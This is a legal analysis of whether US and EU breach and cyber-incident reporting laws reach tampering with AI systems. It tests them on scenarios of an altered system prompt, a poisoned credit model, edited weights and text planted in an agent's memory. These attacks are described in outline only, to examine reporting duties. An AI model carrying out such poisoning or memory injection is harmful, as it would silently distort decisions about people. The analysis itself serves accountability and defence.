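The test in March was the best chance to catch the problem early. On 2,000 past applications with known outcomes, the old model would make about 200 errors and the poisoned one about 220. Chance alone would produce a rise that large roughly one time in fifteen, so few lenders would stop a launch over it. Within the group, errors would rise from about 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, which chance would almost never produce. This evidence was available on March 1, but only to someone who broke the results down by that group.

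Between April and the end of October, 700 people from the group applied, and the poisoning caused about 140 additional wrong decisions. The lender can estimate this number by running the saved applications through the repaired model and counting the decisions that change. The count is approximate because two unpoisoned models would also differ on borderline applicants.

Suppose the law gives the lender 30 days to report. If the period starts at the attack, it ends on February 11, before the poisoned model exists. If it starts when the lender first has reasonable grounds to suspect an attack, it could begin on September 15, although the lender could fairly argue that drift was more likely. The October result is much stronger evidence, but a supplier's clerical error could have produced it. If the period starts only when the lender determines that someone tampered with the data, it never begins,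 because the logs that might have shown whether anyone did no longer exist. The lender also has little reason to pay for a deeper investigation, since the model works again and a finding of tampering would create a duty to report.

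## Personal data breach laws: the US states and the GDPR

Personal data breach laws cover more organizations than any other kind of incident reporting rule. All 50 US states have one, and so does the EU. They apply to almost any business that keeps customer records, including the lender in Scenario B, so they are a natural place to start looking for a duty to report tampering.

### Warning people about stolen data

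California passed the first of the state laws, *Senate Bill No. 1386*, in 2002. The bill opens with findings about identity theft. Criminals were using stolen Social Security numbers to open credit card accounts, write bad checks and buy cars in other people's names. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, more than double the number a year earlier. Victims had to act quickly to limit the damage, so the legislature wanted them to find out promptly that someone might misuse their data.

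This reasoning assumes that most of the harm is still to come. A thief may not have used a stolen number yet, and a person who learns of the theft can cancel a card or block new credit in their name. The company that lost the data usually can't do this for them, so the law requires it to tell them directly.

Some businesses opposed the bill. The Investment Company Institute (2002), a trade association for mutual funds, estimated that one member firm with 15 million shareholders would spend about $5 million on postage after every breach. It expected the notices to alarm people about something outside their control. It also objected that the draft covered information that someone had merely "accessed", so an employee who opened the wrong file by mistake could trigger a mass mailing. The version that became law in September 2002 used "acquired" instead. Whether or not the Institute's objection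 caused the change, the new wording limited the law to the kind of case the findings described, in which a criminal has obtained the data.

Other states followed, ending with Alabama and South Dakota in 2018. Hayes, in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (2020), found the statutes similar, with small differences in wording that are significant when taken together. For tampering, one of the most important differences is the verb each statute uses to define a breach.

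### California: someone must acquire the data

California's breach law for businesses, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that harms the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information the business holds. The state last amended the section in October 2025, and GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the text.

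Whether the statute covers tampering depends mostly on the word "acquisition," which the law doesn't define. In ordinary English, someone who rewrites a record without copying it has not acquired it.

The word "integrity" comes later and describes an effect of the acquisition. If a thief downloads a customer file and then corrupts the original, the theft has compromised the file's integrity, but the event is a breach because of the download. Acquisition is also part of the duty to notify. The business must tell residents if it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorized person has "acquired" their unencrypted information. A lawyer could fairly criticize the drafting, because courts try to give every word some effect and "integrity" adds little if every theft already compromises confidentiality, but this objection probably would not change the result.

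The information must also be on a list. In 2002 the list had three entries: a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, and a financial account number with its access code. Each counted only in combination with a person's name. The list now has eight entries, including medical information and genetic data, and the law separately covers online logins. The list does not include income, repayment history, credit scores or the instructions that an operator gives an AI system.

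California has repeatedly widened the range of data its breach laws cover but kept the verb "acquired". A bill in the state's 2021–2022 session, reproduced by LegiPlex, proposed adding "or accessed" to the law for state agencies. The law for businesses still uses only "acquired".

The word "integrity" appears once more, in a list of reasons for delay. A business may delay its notices for as long as it needs to "restore the reasonable integrity of the data system". Damage to a system can therefore delay a notice the business already owes, but it cannot create a duty to send one.

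Until 2026, California's statute set no fixed deadline. Businesses must now tell the people affected within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach or learning of it from someone else. California is the sixth state with a 30-day limit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A business that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying the residents. A vendor that holds the data for another company must alert that company immediately.

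California sets no minimum level of harm for breach notices, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A business must send them once someone has acquired the listed data, even if misuse is unlikely. An alteration doesn't require notice unless someone also acquires that data, however much damage the alteration does.

### New York: access is enough

New York's statute, *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (New York State Senate, 2025), defines a breach as unauthorized "access to or acquisition of" data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of private information. This definition is wider than the title, which still refers only to acquired information. In deciding whether access occurred, a business may consider signs that someone viewed, used or altered the information. FindLaw (2026) lists the same text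 as current in January 2026.

New York's law treats alteration of data as evidence of access. If an intruder changes the driver's license numbers in an insurer's database, the insurer has to notify the affected New Yorkers within 30 days, even if nobody copied anything. California's law would probably not require notice in this case.

But the information the intruder reached must again be on a list similar to California's. Suppose the attacker in Scenario B opens a table of old loans and marks several hundred repaid ones as defaults. The lender owes those past borrowers a notice if the table includes their names and Social Security numbers, but it owes nobody a notice if it removed both before training its model. The attack damages the model just as much in either case.

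Even where a notice is due, it could fail to reveal the tampering. New York requires a description of the kinds of information that the intruder accessed or acquired, along with advice on where to learn about preventing identity theft. The lender could meet these requirements without mentioning the credit model. The notice would warn past borrowers that their Social Security numbers might be at risk, but applicants whom the model had wrongly refused would not learn about the error.

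Both states exempt employees who access or acquire the data in good faith for the business's purposes. An employee who opens loan records to poison them is not acting in good faith, so the exemption should not apply.

New York requires businesses to report more breaches to state officials than California does. A business that has to notify even one New York resident must also tell the attorney general, the department of state and the state police. Companies regulated by the Department of Financial Services must tell that department too. Its cybersecurity regulation also requires them to report incidents that are reasonably likely to do material harm to their normal operations, whether or not personal data is involved. Scenario B might be reportable under that rule, although the lender could argue that a one-point rise in its overall error rate is not material.

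### The GDPR: alteration counts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach can occur even if no one takes the data. Article 4(12) defines such a breach as "a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or unauthorized access to it. *Guidelines 9/2022* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national regulators, groups breaches by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. An integrity breach is an unauthorized or accidental alteration of personal data, such as an intruder changing the blood type in a patient's file.

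The GDPR's definition of personal data is also much broader than the lists in US state laws. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes a credit score and usually a note about the user in an AI assistant's memory.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organization responsible for the data must report a breach to its national regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk is likely to be high. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. The regulation's introductory text includes discrimination, identity theft and financial loss among the harms a breach can cause, so its idea of harm is wider than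 the one behind California's law.

By October 20 in the example timeline for Scenario B, the lender knew that one batch of data had distorted its model but could not tell whether the cause was an accident or an attack. It may not need to know under the GDPR, because the regulation's definition of a breach includes the word "accidental." The EDPB treats an organization as aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. If the lender reached that point on October 20, its report would be due on October 23. The lender would have a defense if a supplier had simply sent wrong figures, since data can be inaccurate without a security failure.

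### When tampering alters personal data

Whether data poisoning falls under the GDPR depends on what the attacker plants. If the attacker in Scenario B changes the repayment history of real borrowers, this is an integrity breach, even if the records use codes instead of names, as long as the lender can link the codes back to people. If the attacker instead adds borrowers who do not exist, it is hard to say whose data has changed, even though the model may learn the same bias. Gibberish planted on public web pages to create a backdoor is not personal data, because it does not relate to anyone.

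The people harmed are also often not the people whose records were altered. Article 33 refers to risks to "natural persons" in general, so the lender should count the risk to new applicants when deciding whether to report to the regulator. But Article 34 requires it to tell "the data subject", which most naturally means the person whose data the breach affected. Those would be the past borrowers with false defaults on their records. The roughly 140 applicants who got a wrong decision because of the poisoning might not be told.

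A lawyer for those applicants could argue that their scores are also personal data and that the poisoning made the scores wrong. This argument is reasonable for an existing customer, because the lender has overwritten a sound score with a bad one, which looks like an alteration. A new applicant never had a sound score to alter, so that case fits better under the GDPR's separate principle that personal data must be accurate, which carries no duty to report. The EDPB's breach guidelines contain no example of a poisoned model, so a lender would have to decide for itself whether the poisoning counts as a breach.

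An agent's memory is a simpler case because it consists of notes that people can read. If someone changes "allergic to penicillin" to "no known allergies" in the memory of a patient's health assistant, the altered medical data could kill the patient. The operator should tell both the regulator and the patient. Adding "prefers this cloud provider" to an executive's AI assistant's memory probably also alters personal data, but it creates little risk to the executive personally.

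The weights are the hardest part to classify because models can memorize pieces of their training data, including personal details. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data. On the EDPB's view, the weights of some models contain personal data, and an intruder who edits them has had unauthorized access to that data. The duty to report would then depend on what the model had memorized. The same edit to a model that had memorized no personal data would fall outside the GDPR, however dangerous the new behavior.

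### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a higher threshold as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Organizations would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a summary of the proposal, adds that the EU would have a common reporting template. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, support the change. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that they expect it to reduce paperwork without weakening protection.

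Regulators receive these reports, so their willingness to have fewer of them deserves some weight, but tampering may be an exception. Operators must currently report breaches that pose a risk, even if the risk isn't high. An operator that has just found altered records often doesn't know what the alteration will do, and it could reasonably conclude that the incident poses some risk but not a high one. Under the Commission's proposal, it would have no duty to report until the evidence pointed to a high risk.

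The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same data could be personal for one organization and not for another. Under that definition, a company that trains credit models for lenders on coded records it cannot link to anyone might have had no personal data to breach. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this change and kept the existing definition.

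The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the Council had replaced the Commission's single EU portal for incident reports with an entry point in each country. Negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had its own position.

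Parliament has been slower. Two of its committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* dates the latest committee amendments it found to July 27. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split within the European People's Party, the largest political group, had paused the talks inside Parliament. EU leaders had asked for a deal on all such packages by the end of 2026, but that now looks unlikely for this one. As of early December 2026, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold still apply.

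### Should these laws cover a poisoned model?

Gold argues that breach laws are outdated. A poisoned credit-scoring model does real harm, but no "record" has been "acquired" in the sense of California's privacy law, New York's SHIELD Act or Article 33 of the GDPR. The company risks public alarm and lawsuits if it sends notices that the law may not require, but a regulator may punish it if it keeps quiet and the incident later comes out.

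The objection about acquisition fits California best. In 2019, the SHIELD Act extended New York's definition of a breach to include access, and the GDPR has covered alteration from the start. Tampering with Gold's model can still fall outside both laws because the attacker may never touch a record about a real person or one that contains the listed data.

A good defense of the narrower laws is that they exist so that people can protect themselves. California, for example, requires every notice to have a section headed "What You Can Do". In Scenario A, the company could suggest little in that section beyond being suspicious of the chatbot's recent political answers. People who get many warnings they can't act on may also stop reading the ones they can, such as a notice about their Social Security number. The Investment Company Institute made a related complaint in 2002, that notices would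 needlessly worry people whose information nobody had touched. On this view, tampering may well deserve a report to somebody, but not a breach notice to the public.

This defense is much weaker for Scenario B. Wrongly refused applicants can take useful steps, such as asking for a review or applying again, but they have no reason to unless they are told the model was faulty. The lender can use its saved applications to work out roughly whom to contact. If notices are meant to help people limit damage they can't see for themselves, these applicants have a better claim to one than a customer whose bank has already replaced a stolen card.

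The Institute also warned in its letter that a reporting duty that begins when a company discovers a breach favors companies that never look for one. This problem is worse for tampering. Fraud committed with stolen data may eventually expose the breach, but a subtly poisoned model may produce nothing that an outsider would recognize as an attack, so discovery depends much more on whether the company looks.

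### The four scenarios

The table gives the likely result if the attacker does only what is described. "Report" includes notifying the people affected.

| Scenario | California | New York | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Political claim added to a chatbot's system prompt | No report | No report | No report in most cases |
| **B.** Poisoned credit-scoring model | No report unless someone acquired listed data | Report if the attacker reached listed data | Probably a report if real people's records changed; doubtful if the attacker invented borrowers |
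| **C.** Edited weights of an unreleased model | No report | No report in practice | Possibly a report, if personal data can be extracted from the model |
| **D.** Text planted in a company agent's memory | No report | No report | Perhaps a breach, but probably too little risk to require a report |

Scenario A has an exception under the GDPR, because a prompt that names a living person contains personal data. The line someone added to Grok's prompt in February 2025, for example, named Elon Musk and Donald Trump. If an intruder inserted a false accusation against a private individual, that person could argue that the operator had suffered a reportable breach, but nobody could make that argument about a general political slogan.

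Where an operator stores its prompts can also affect whether an incident must be reported. McKinsey kept Lilli's prompts in the same database as millions of chat messages. An intruder who rewrote a prompt and copied the chats could trigger all three laws, but only because of the copying, and only if the chats contained the kinds of data those laws cover.

In Scenario C, someone could claim that an American developer's model had memorized their name and Social Security number, and that the intruder "accessed" both by opening the weights file. New York's wording might barely cover this, but a company is unlikely to send notices for that reason. The GDPR is a more serious concern because, if the weights do contain personal data, the developer must be able to show that the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it doesn't yet know what the edit does. It could point out that the model is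 unreleased and that it can restore a clean copy, but those facts would help less if the intruder had also copied the file.

Under the GDPR, whether Scenario D must be reported depends on whose agent was affected. The chief financial officer's company may have overpaid for cloud services by millions, but the GDPR protects people, and a company's commercial loss does not put their rights and freedoms at risk. If the same technique planted advice in the memory of a patient's health assistant, or steered a retired person's savings into a bad investment, the operator would find it much harder to justify not reporting it. California and New York law would still not require a report, because the sender of the planted text never sees what else the memory contains.

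## US disclosure of cyber incidents: the SEC rule and CIRCIA

Two US federal rules cover cyber incidents whether or not personal data is involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires public companies to tell investors about important incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require banks, power companies and other providers of essential services to report incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, but this requirement had not yet taken effect in November 2026.

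### What the SEC counts as an incident

Public companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between regular reports. Since 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required them to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents. A companion rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, defines an incident as any unauthorized occurrence that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a company's information systems or of "any information residing therein".

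System prompts, training data and weights are information in a company's systems, so tampering with any of them fits this definition. The word "jeopardizes" means an incident can count before it does damage. Many commenters wanted the definition limited to actual harm, but the SEC (2023) kept the word, reasoning that a threat alone can occasionally materially affect a company.

The definition includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a bank that rents its credit model can't ignore tampering on the vendor's servers. It can also include accidents, since the SEC generally treats an accidental occurrence as unauthorized. Insiders can cause incidents too. The SEC's 2022 proposal, published on GovInfo, gives the example of someone who "exceeded authorized access" and altered sensitive business information. An employee who is allowed to open a chatbot's prompt but rewrites it without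 approval might well fit that description.

### Would an investor care?

A company has to disclose an incident only if it is material, which means there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" when deciding whether to invest. The SEC took this test from Supreme Court cases on securities law and expects companies to resolve doubts in favor of investors.

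The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold for materiality. An incident can be material because it damages a company's reputation or customer relationships, or because it could lead to lawsuits or a regulator's investigation. According to the 2022 proposal, even an unlikely loss can be material if it would be large enough. This helps the rule cover tampering, because a company may not know for some time what an altered system has done.

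But materiality depends on the size of the company. If tampering with a chatbot costs its owner $20 million, the loss is 20% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $100 million, but 0.005% for one with sales of $400 billion. The largest companies also tend to have the most users, so the tampering that reaches the most people may matter least to investors. Amazon, for example, would have had a good argument that the attack on Amazon Q was immaterial.

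xAI and McKinsey, the other two companies with incidents described earlier, were private at the time and did not have to file a Form 8-K. When the SEC adopted the rule, it estimated that about 7,300 operating companies filed on its domestic forms and 1,174 on its foreign ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are public companies, and a private AI developer comes under the rule once it registers shares for sale to the public. Foreign companies have a lighter duty and must give the SEC information about a material incident only if they disclose or publicize it elsewhere.

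### Four business days

A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. If it decides on a Friday, the filing is normally due the following Thursday. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a board committee's meeting and extending the company's own deadlines for assessing an incident's severity.

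The SEC also wrote that when an attack affects a company's "crown jewels", the company may know enough to judge materiality before it knows the full extent of the damage. This could apply to an AI developer whose model weights have been altered. The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety, usually for up to 60 days in total.

None of this requires a company to look for tampering. Item 106 requires companies to describe each year their processes, "if any", for managing material cyber risks, so a company with no way to check its models can comply by describing the processes it does have.

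Even a company that files may not reveal much about the tampering. The SEC's 2022 proposal would have made companies state whether data had been "stolen, altered, accessed" or otherwise misused. The SEC dropped that requirement when it narrowed the rule to avoid helping attackers. Companies must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the business. They can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response. A bank might therefore disclose an incident in its lending systems without making clear that its model had wrongly refused loans to some applicants.

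### Why the SEC rule leaves so much out

When commenters asked the SEC to align Item 1.05 more closely with other agencies' rules, it answered that the rule is for investors, rather than for regulators or the people an incident affects. The SEC never meant it to be a safety warning. If companies had to file a report for every altered prompt, investors would have trouble finding the incidents that change what a company is worth.

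SEC staff have already tried to prevent that kind of clutter. In May 2024, Gerding, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents (Debevoise, 2025). Companies can disclose those voluntarily under Item 8.01 instead. A company that does so before judging materiality must still make that judgment without unreasonable delay (Gerding, 2024).

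Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 of them, a tiny fraction of the companies the rule covers, used Item 1.05. Some other companies may have failed to report incidents they should have, but a materiality test should produce few filings.

This seems a good defense of the SEC's rule. It is also a good reason not to rely on the rule to reveal AI tampering, since the rule works as intended when a company doesn't disclose an incident that harms the public but not its shareholders.

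On April 10, 2026, five trade associations for banks and securities firms asked the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, according to Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. The associations argue in their *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (SIFMA, 2026) that the older disclosure rules already deal adequately with material incidents. Rescinding the two items would remove both the four-day deadline and the definition that mentions integrity.

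Item 1.05 was still in use in the summer of 2026. River Financial Corp filed a disclosure under it on June 25 and amended the filing three times over the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide. The disclosure overhaul the SEC proposed in November 2026 concerns executive and director pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

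### CIRCIA: reports to the government

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 to help the federal government respond to attacks and warn other potential victims. Agencies can share the reports with each other but can publish what they learn only in anonymized form. This suits tampering better than an announcement to investors, because CISA can warn other users of a poisoned dataset without naming the company that reported it.

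Companies will have to report a "substantial" cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, an incident is substantial if it leads to any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an information system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems and processes
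- a disruption of the company's ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorized access through a compromised cloud provider or other data host, or through an attack on the company's supply chain

Tampering is a loss of integrity, but the proposal covers such a loss only if it is "substantial", and it sets no numerical threshold. CIRCIA also excludes events that threaten a system "imminently, but not actually", so an attack that the company stops in time doesn't count. This exclusion doesn't apply once an attacker has altered a model, even if the model hasn't yet hurt anyone.

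The proposed CIRCIA rule would apply to an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. That is about 37 times as many as the SEC's rule covers, and it includes private companies. The rule would generally cover organizations in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, plus some smaller ones with important roles. AI is not one of the sectors, but information technology is, so the rule would probably cover a large AI developer.

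CISA missed an October 2025 deadline set by Congress for the final rule. A funding lapse at its parent department then delayed public meetings planned for spring 2026. CISA held them in June, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) examined them for signs of what the agency might change in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. CISA also missed its next target, September 2026, which Nextgov reported in *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

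CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on November 10. Only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA then. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, so the final version may cover less than the proposal.

CISA also introduced a more detailed reporting form on November 9. The form covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and uses terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's main catalog of attack techniques, for the attacker's actions. ATT&CK has an entry for manipulating stored data, which would fit poisoned loan records. But MITRE lists techniques specific to AI, such as memory poisoning, in a separate catalog, so the form may record an intruder's method of entry more precisely than what the intruder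 did to a model.

### Scenario B at a listed bank

Suppose the lender in Scenario B is a listed bank with an annual profit of $50 million. If all of the roughly 140 additional wrong decisions are refusals, and each refused loan would have earned $2,000, the bank has lost about $280,000. Few investors would care about a loss of about 0.6% of annual profit.

Investors might care a great deal about the legal consequences. If the targeted group is defined by race or sex, the bank could face a fair-lending investigation and lawsuits. An expected settlement of $10 million would be a fifth of its annual profit, and the bank should then disclose the incident. If the attacker had instead targeted people who had recently moved house, the same number of applicants would have lost loans, but the bank would probably have no duty to tell investors.

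On October 20 the bank still didn't know whether someone had attacked the model. That isn't a good reason to delay deciding whether the matter is material, because an accident can also be an incident under the SEC's rule. If the bank decides it is material, it can file what it knows and amend the filing later, as River Financial did.

A bank that rents the model may have less information about an incident. The SEC generally doesn't require companies to seek information from a vendor outside their usual channels of communication, and it recognizes that the vendor, its customer, both or neither may have to disclose. If credit models are the vendor's only product, the incident could be material to the vendor but not to the bank.

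Under CIRCIA, the bank would probably be covered, since financial services is one of the 16 sectors. Whether it had to report would depend on what "substantial" means. The bank could point out that its overall error rate rose by only one percentage point and that it never stopped lending. CISA could answer that errors tripled for the targeted group, which is a serious loss of integrity in a system meant to judge individual applicants. CISA seems to have the better argument, but a bank couldn't be sure from the proposed wording.

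The 72 hours could start on October 20, as they could under the GDPR. But an honest mistake by a data supplier is probably not a cyber incident under CIRCIA, so the bank might wait for evidence of an attack, even though the logs that might have shown one were deleted. The case would be clearer if the attacker had entered the bank's network through a hacked software supplier. Under the proposal, that access would be reportable whatever happened to the model.

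### Scenarios A, C and D

**Scenario C**, in which someone alters the weights of an unreleased frontier model, is the strongest case for a report under CIRCIA. The developer knows that the file has lost its integrity, and the model may be the most valuable thing the company has. A covered developer should probably report the incident, because an intruder who can rewrite the weights has extensive access to its systems, though the developer could restore a clean copy and argue that the loss was brief.

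The outcome under the SEC's rule is less certain. If a listed developer has to postpone a release that investors are counting on, the incident is likely to be material. If the developer restores the file the same day and finds no sign of theft, the incident may not be material, particularly if the company earns most of its money from something else.

In **Scenario A**, the altered system prompt is an incident under the SEC's definition, but a large company would probably not have to disclose it. A small listed company whose only product is the chatbot might have to if customers or advertisers began to leave. It is doubtful that CIRCIA would require a report. The change affects every user, which suggests a substantial loss of integrity, but the service keeps running and the operator can remove the added sentence in minutes.

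**Scenario D** probably requires no report under either rule. The company's loss is only the difference between the cloud contract it signed and a better one, and one executive's altered notes are unlikely to count as a substantial loss of integrity.

If one attacker planted text in the assistant's memory for thousands of customers, the provider would have to consider the combined effect on its business, because the SEC's definition includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The provider would first have to notice that thousands of small changes, each in a separate customer's memory, had the same source.

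## EU cybersecurity law: NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two EU cybersecurity laws, like the SEC's rule and CIRCIA, apply whether or not an incident involves personal data. The *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), usually called NIS2, covers organizations that run important services, and the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers companies that sell software and connected devices. Both explicitly protect integrity, and neither makes reporting depend on whether an incident would matter to investors. They are therefore the hardest test of the claim that tampering with AI systems goes unreported.

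### What NIS2 counts as an incident

NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services accessed through a network. System prompts, training data, weights and an agent's memory are stored data, so an unauthorized change to any of them fits the definition, whether or not the model's behavior is itself a "service".

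Under Article 23 of NIS2, organizations have to report only significant incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organization's services, financial loss to the organization, or considerable damage, financial or not, to other people or organizations. The Art of Service's *NIS2 Directive Art.23.1*, a compliance vendor's page, interprets this to include contained events that could have gone further. That interpretation is sensible for an altered model that the operator repaired before it hurt anyone, but an attack that the operator blocked completely is different because it compromised nothing.

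The organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and say whether it suspects a malicious act. It must send a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity, within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to a national authority or the country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Under the European Union's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022), the organization must also, where appropriate, tell its customers about incidents likely to disrupt their service. Reporting in stages suits tampering, because a developer can say on the first day that someone changed a file and explain a month later what the change did.

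NIS2 may change. The European Commission (2025) made cybersecurity incident reporting one of three main subjects of its proposed Digital Omnibus, which would also raise the GDPR's reporting threshold. For NIS2, the proposal would mostly change where companies send their reports. It was not yet law in early December 2026.

### Thresholds for online services

The general wording of Article 23 leaves a lot to judgment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more precise thresholds for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, search engines and social networks. For all of them, an incident is significant if it directly costs the company more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that smaller incidents count together if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice within six months and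 jointly pass that limit.

Cloud providers also have their own thresholds. Mayer Brown (2024) lists a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, and limited availability for more than an hour that affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. Under the European Union's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024), if the provider suspects a malicious act, any compromise of the integrity of data related to the service is significant, however few users it affects. Otherwise, the compromise is significant when it affects more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million.

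These rules fit an altered system prompt surprisingly well. If a hosted chatbot has 10 million users in the EU, a compromise without suspected malice becomes significant once it affects more than 500,000 of them, and a change to the system prompt affects all 10 million. The operator therefore couldn't avoid reporting by saying that the employee responsible meant well, as xAI's co-founder did in February 2025. It would have to argue that the edit did not compromise integrity, which is difficult for a company that has publicly called such an edit an "unauthorized modification".

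### Does NIS2 cover AI companies?

NIS2 applies to listed sectors, such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. AI development is not on the list, so a company that only trains models and publishes their weights may have no duties under the directive.

Under NIS2, a company that hosts an AI service has duties if it is at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 or more employees, and the service counts as cloud computing. NIS2 defines cloud computing as on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". This definition suits a developer that sells businesses as much access to its models as they need. It suits a consumer chatbot less well, since the user just types questions. NIS2 does not specify whether a chatbot is a cloud service. But according to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 applies to software as a service, meaning programs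 that run on the provider's computers and that customers use over the internet, and a regulator could reasonably put a large chatbot in that category.

This question does not arise for some chatbots because they are part of another listed service. Grok, for example, replies to posts on X, and social networks are on the list.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on September 11, 2026. They also apply to products already on the market by then. Manufacturers, including software companies, must report severe incidents affecting a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a product that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission.

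An incident can be severe even if nobody has been hurt. It is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to keep "sensitive or important data or functions" confidential, authentic, unaltered and available, or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines for reporting a severe incident match those in NIS2, with a first notification due within 24 hours, a second within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the second. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of official guidance, the test for when a manufacturer becomes "aware" of an incident is the same as under the GDPR.

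Manufacturers report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CSIRT that receives a report passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is slow, the CSIRT can tell them instead. Reporting does not by itself increase the company's liability, which removes one reason not to report. The Act also allows voluntary reports of near misses, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the platform will accept those only in a later phase.

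### Downloaded products and hosted services

cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent summary, explains that the Act's scope depends on where software runs. A downloaded app or browser extension is a product under the Act, while a service that people use only through a browser generally is not. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, quotes the guidance that the Commission published on July 27, 2026: software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a product for that reason alone. The guidance is not binding.

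However, a product includes any remote processing it needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the processing software or had it built to order. A chatbot's phone app can't answer anything without the model on the company's servers, so a company that makes both the app and the model may bring the model under the Act by releasing the app. If the company offered the chatbot only in a browser, tampering with the same model could fall outside the Act.

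The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) limits what counts as a manufacturer's own remote processing. If an app relies on a ready-made online service from another company, the draft treats that service like a bought-in component instead. Many businesses rent their AI models as this kind of service.

The draft's example of a banking app is more awkward, because it counts the interface that receives the app's requests as part of the product, but not the bank's ledger behind it. The draft does this even though it acknowledges that someone who compromised the ledger could change what the app displays. An AI company could argue that its model also sits behind an interface. The comparison is not very convincing for a chatbot app, whose purpose is to deliver the model's answers, whereas a ledger serves the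 whole bank. It would be stronger if the app were a minor use of a model that the developer also sells to thousands of businesses.

McKinsey's Lilli was an internal tool, so the Act would not have applied to it. Even for a product on the market, the Act's preamble exempts flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting.

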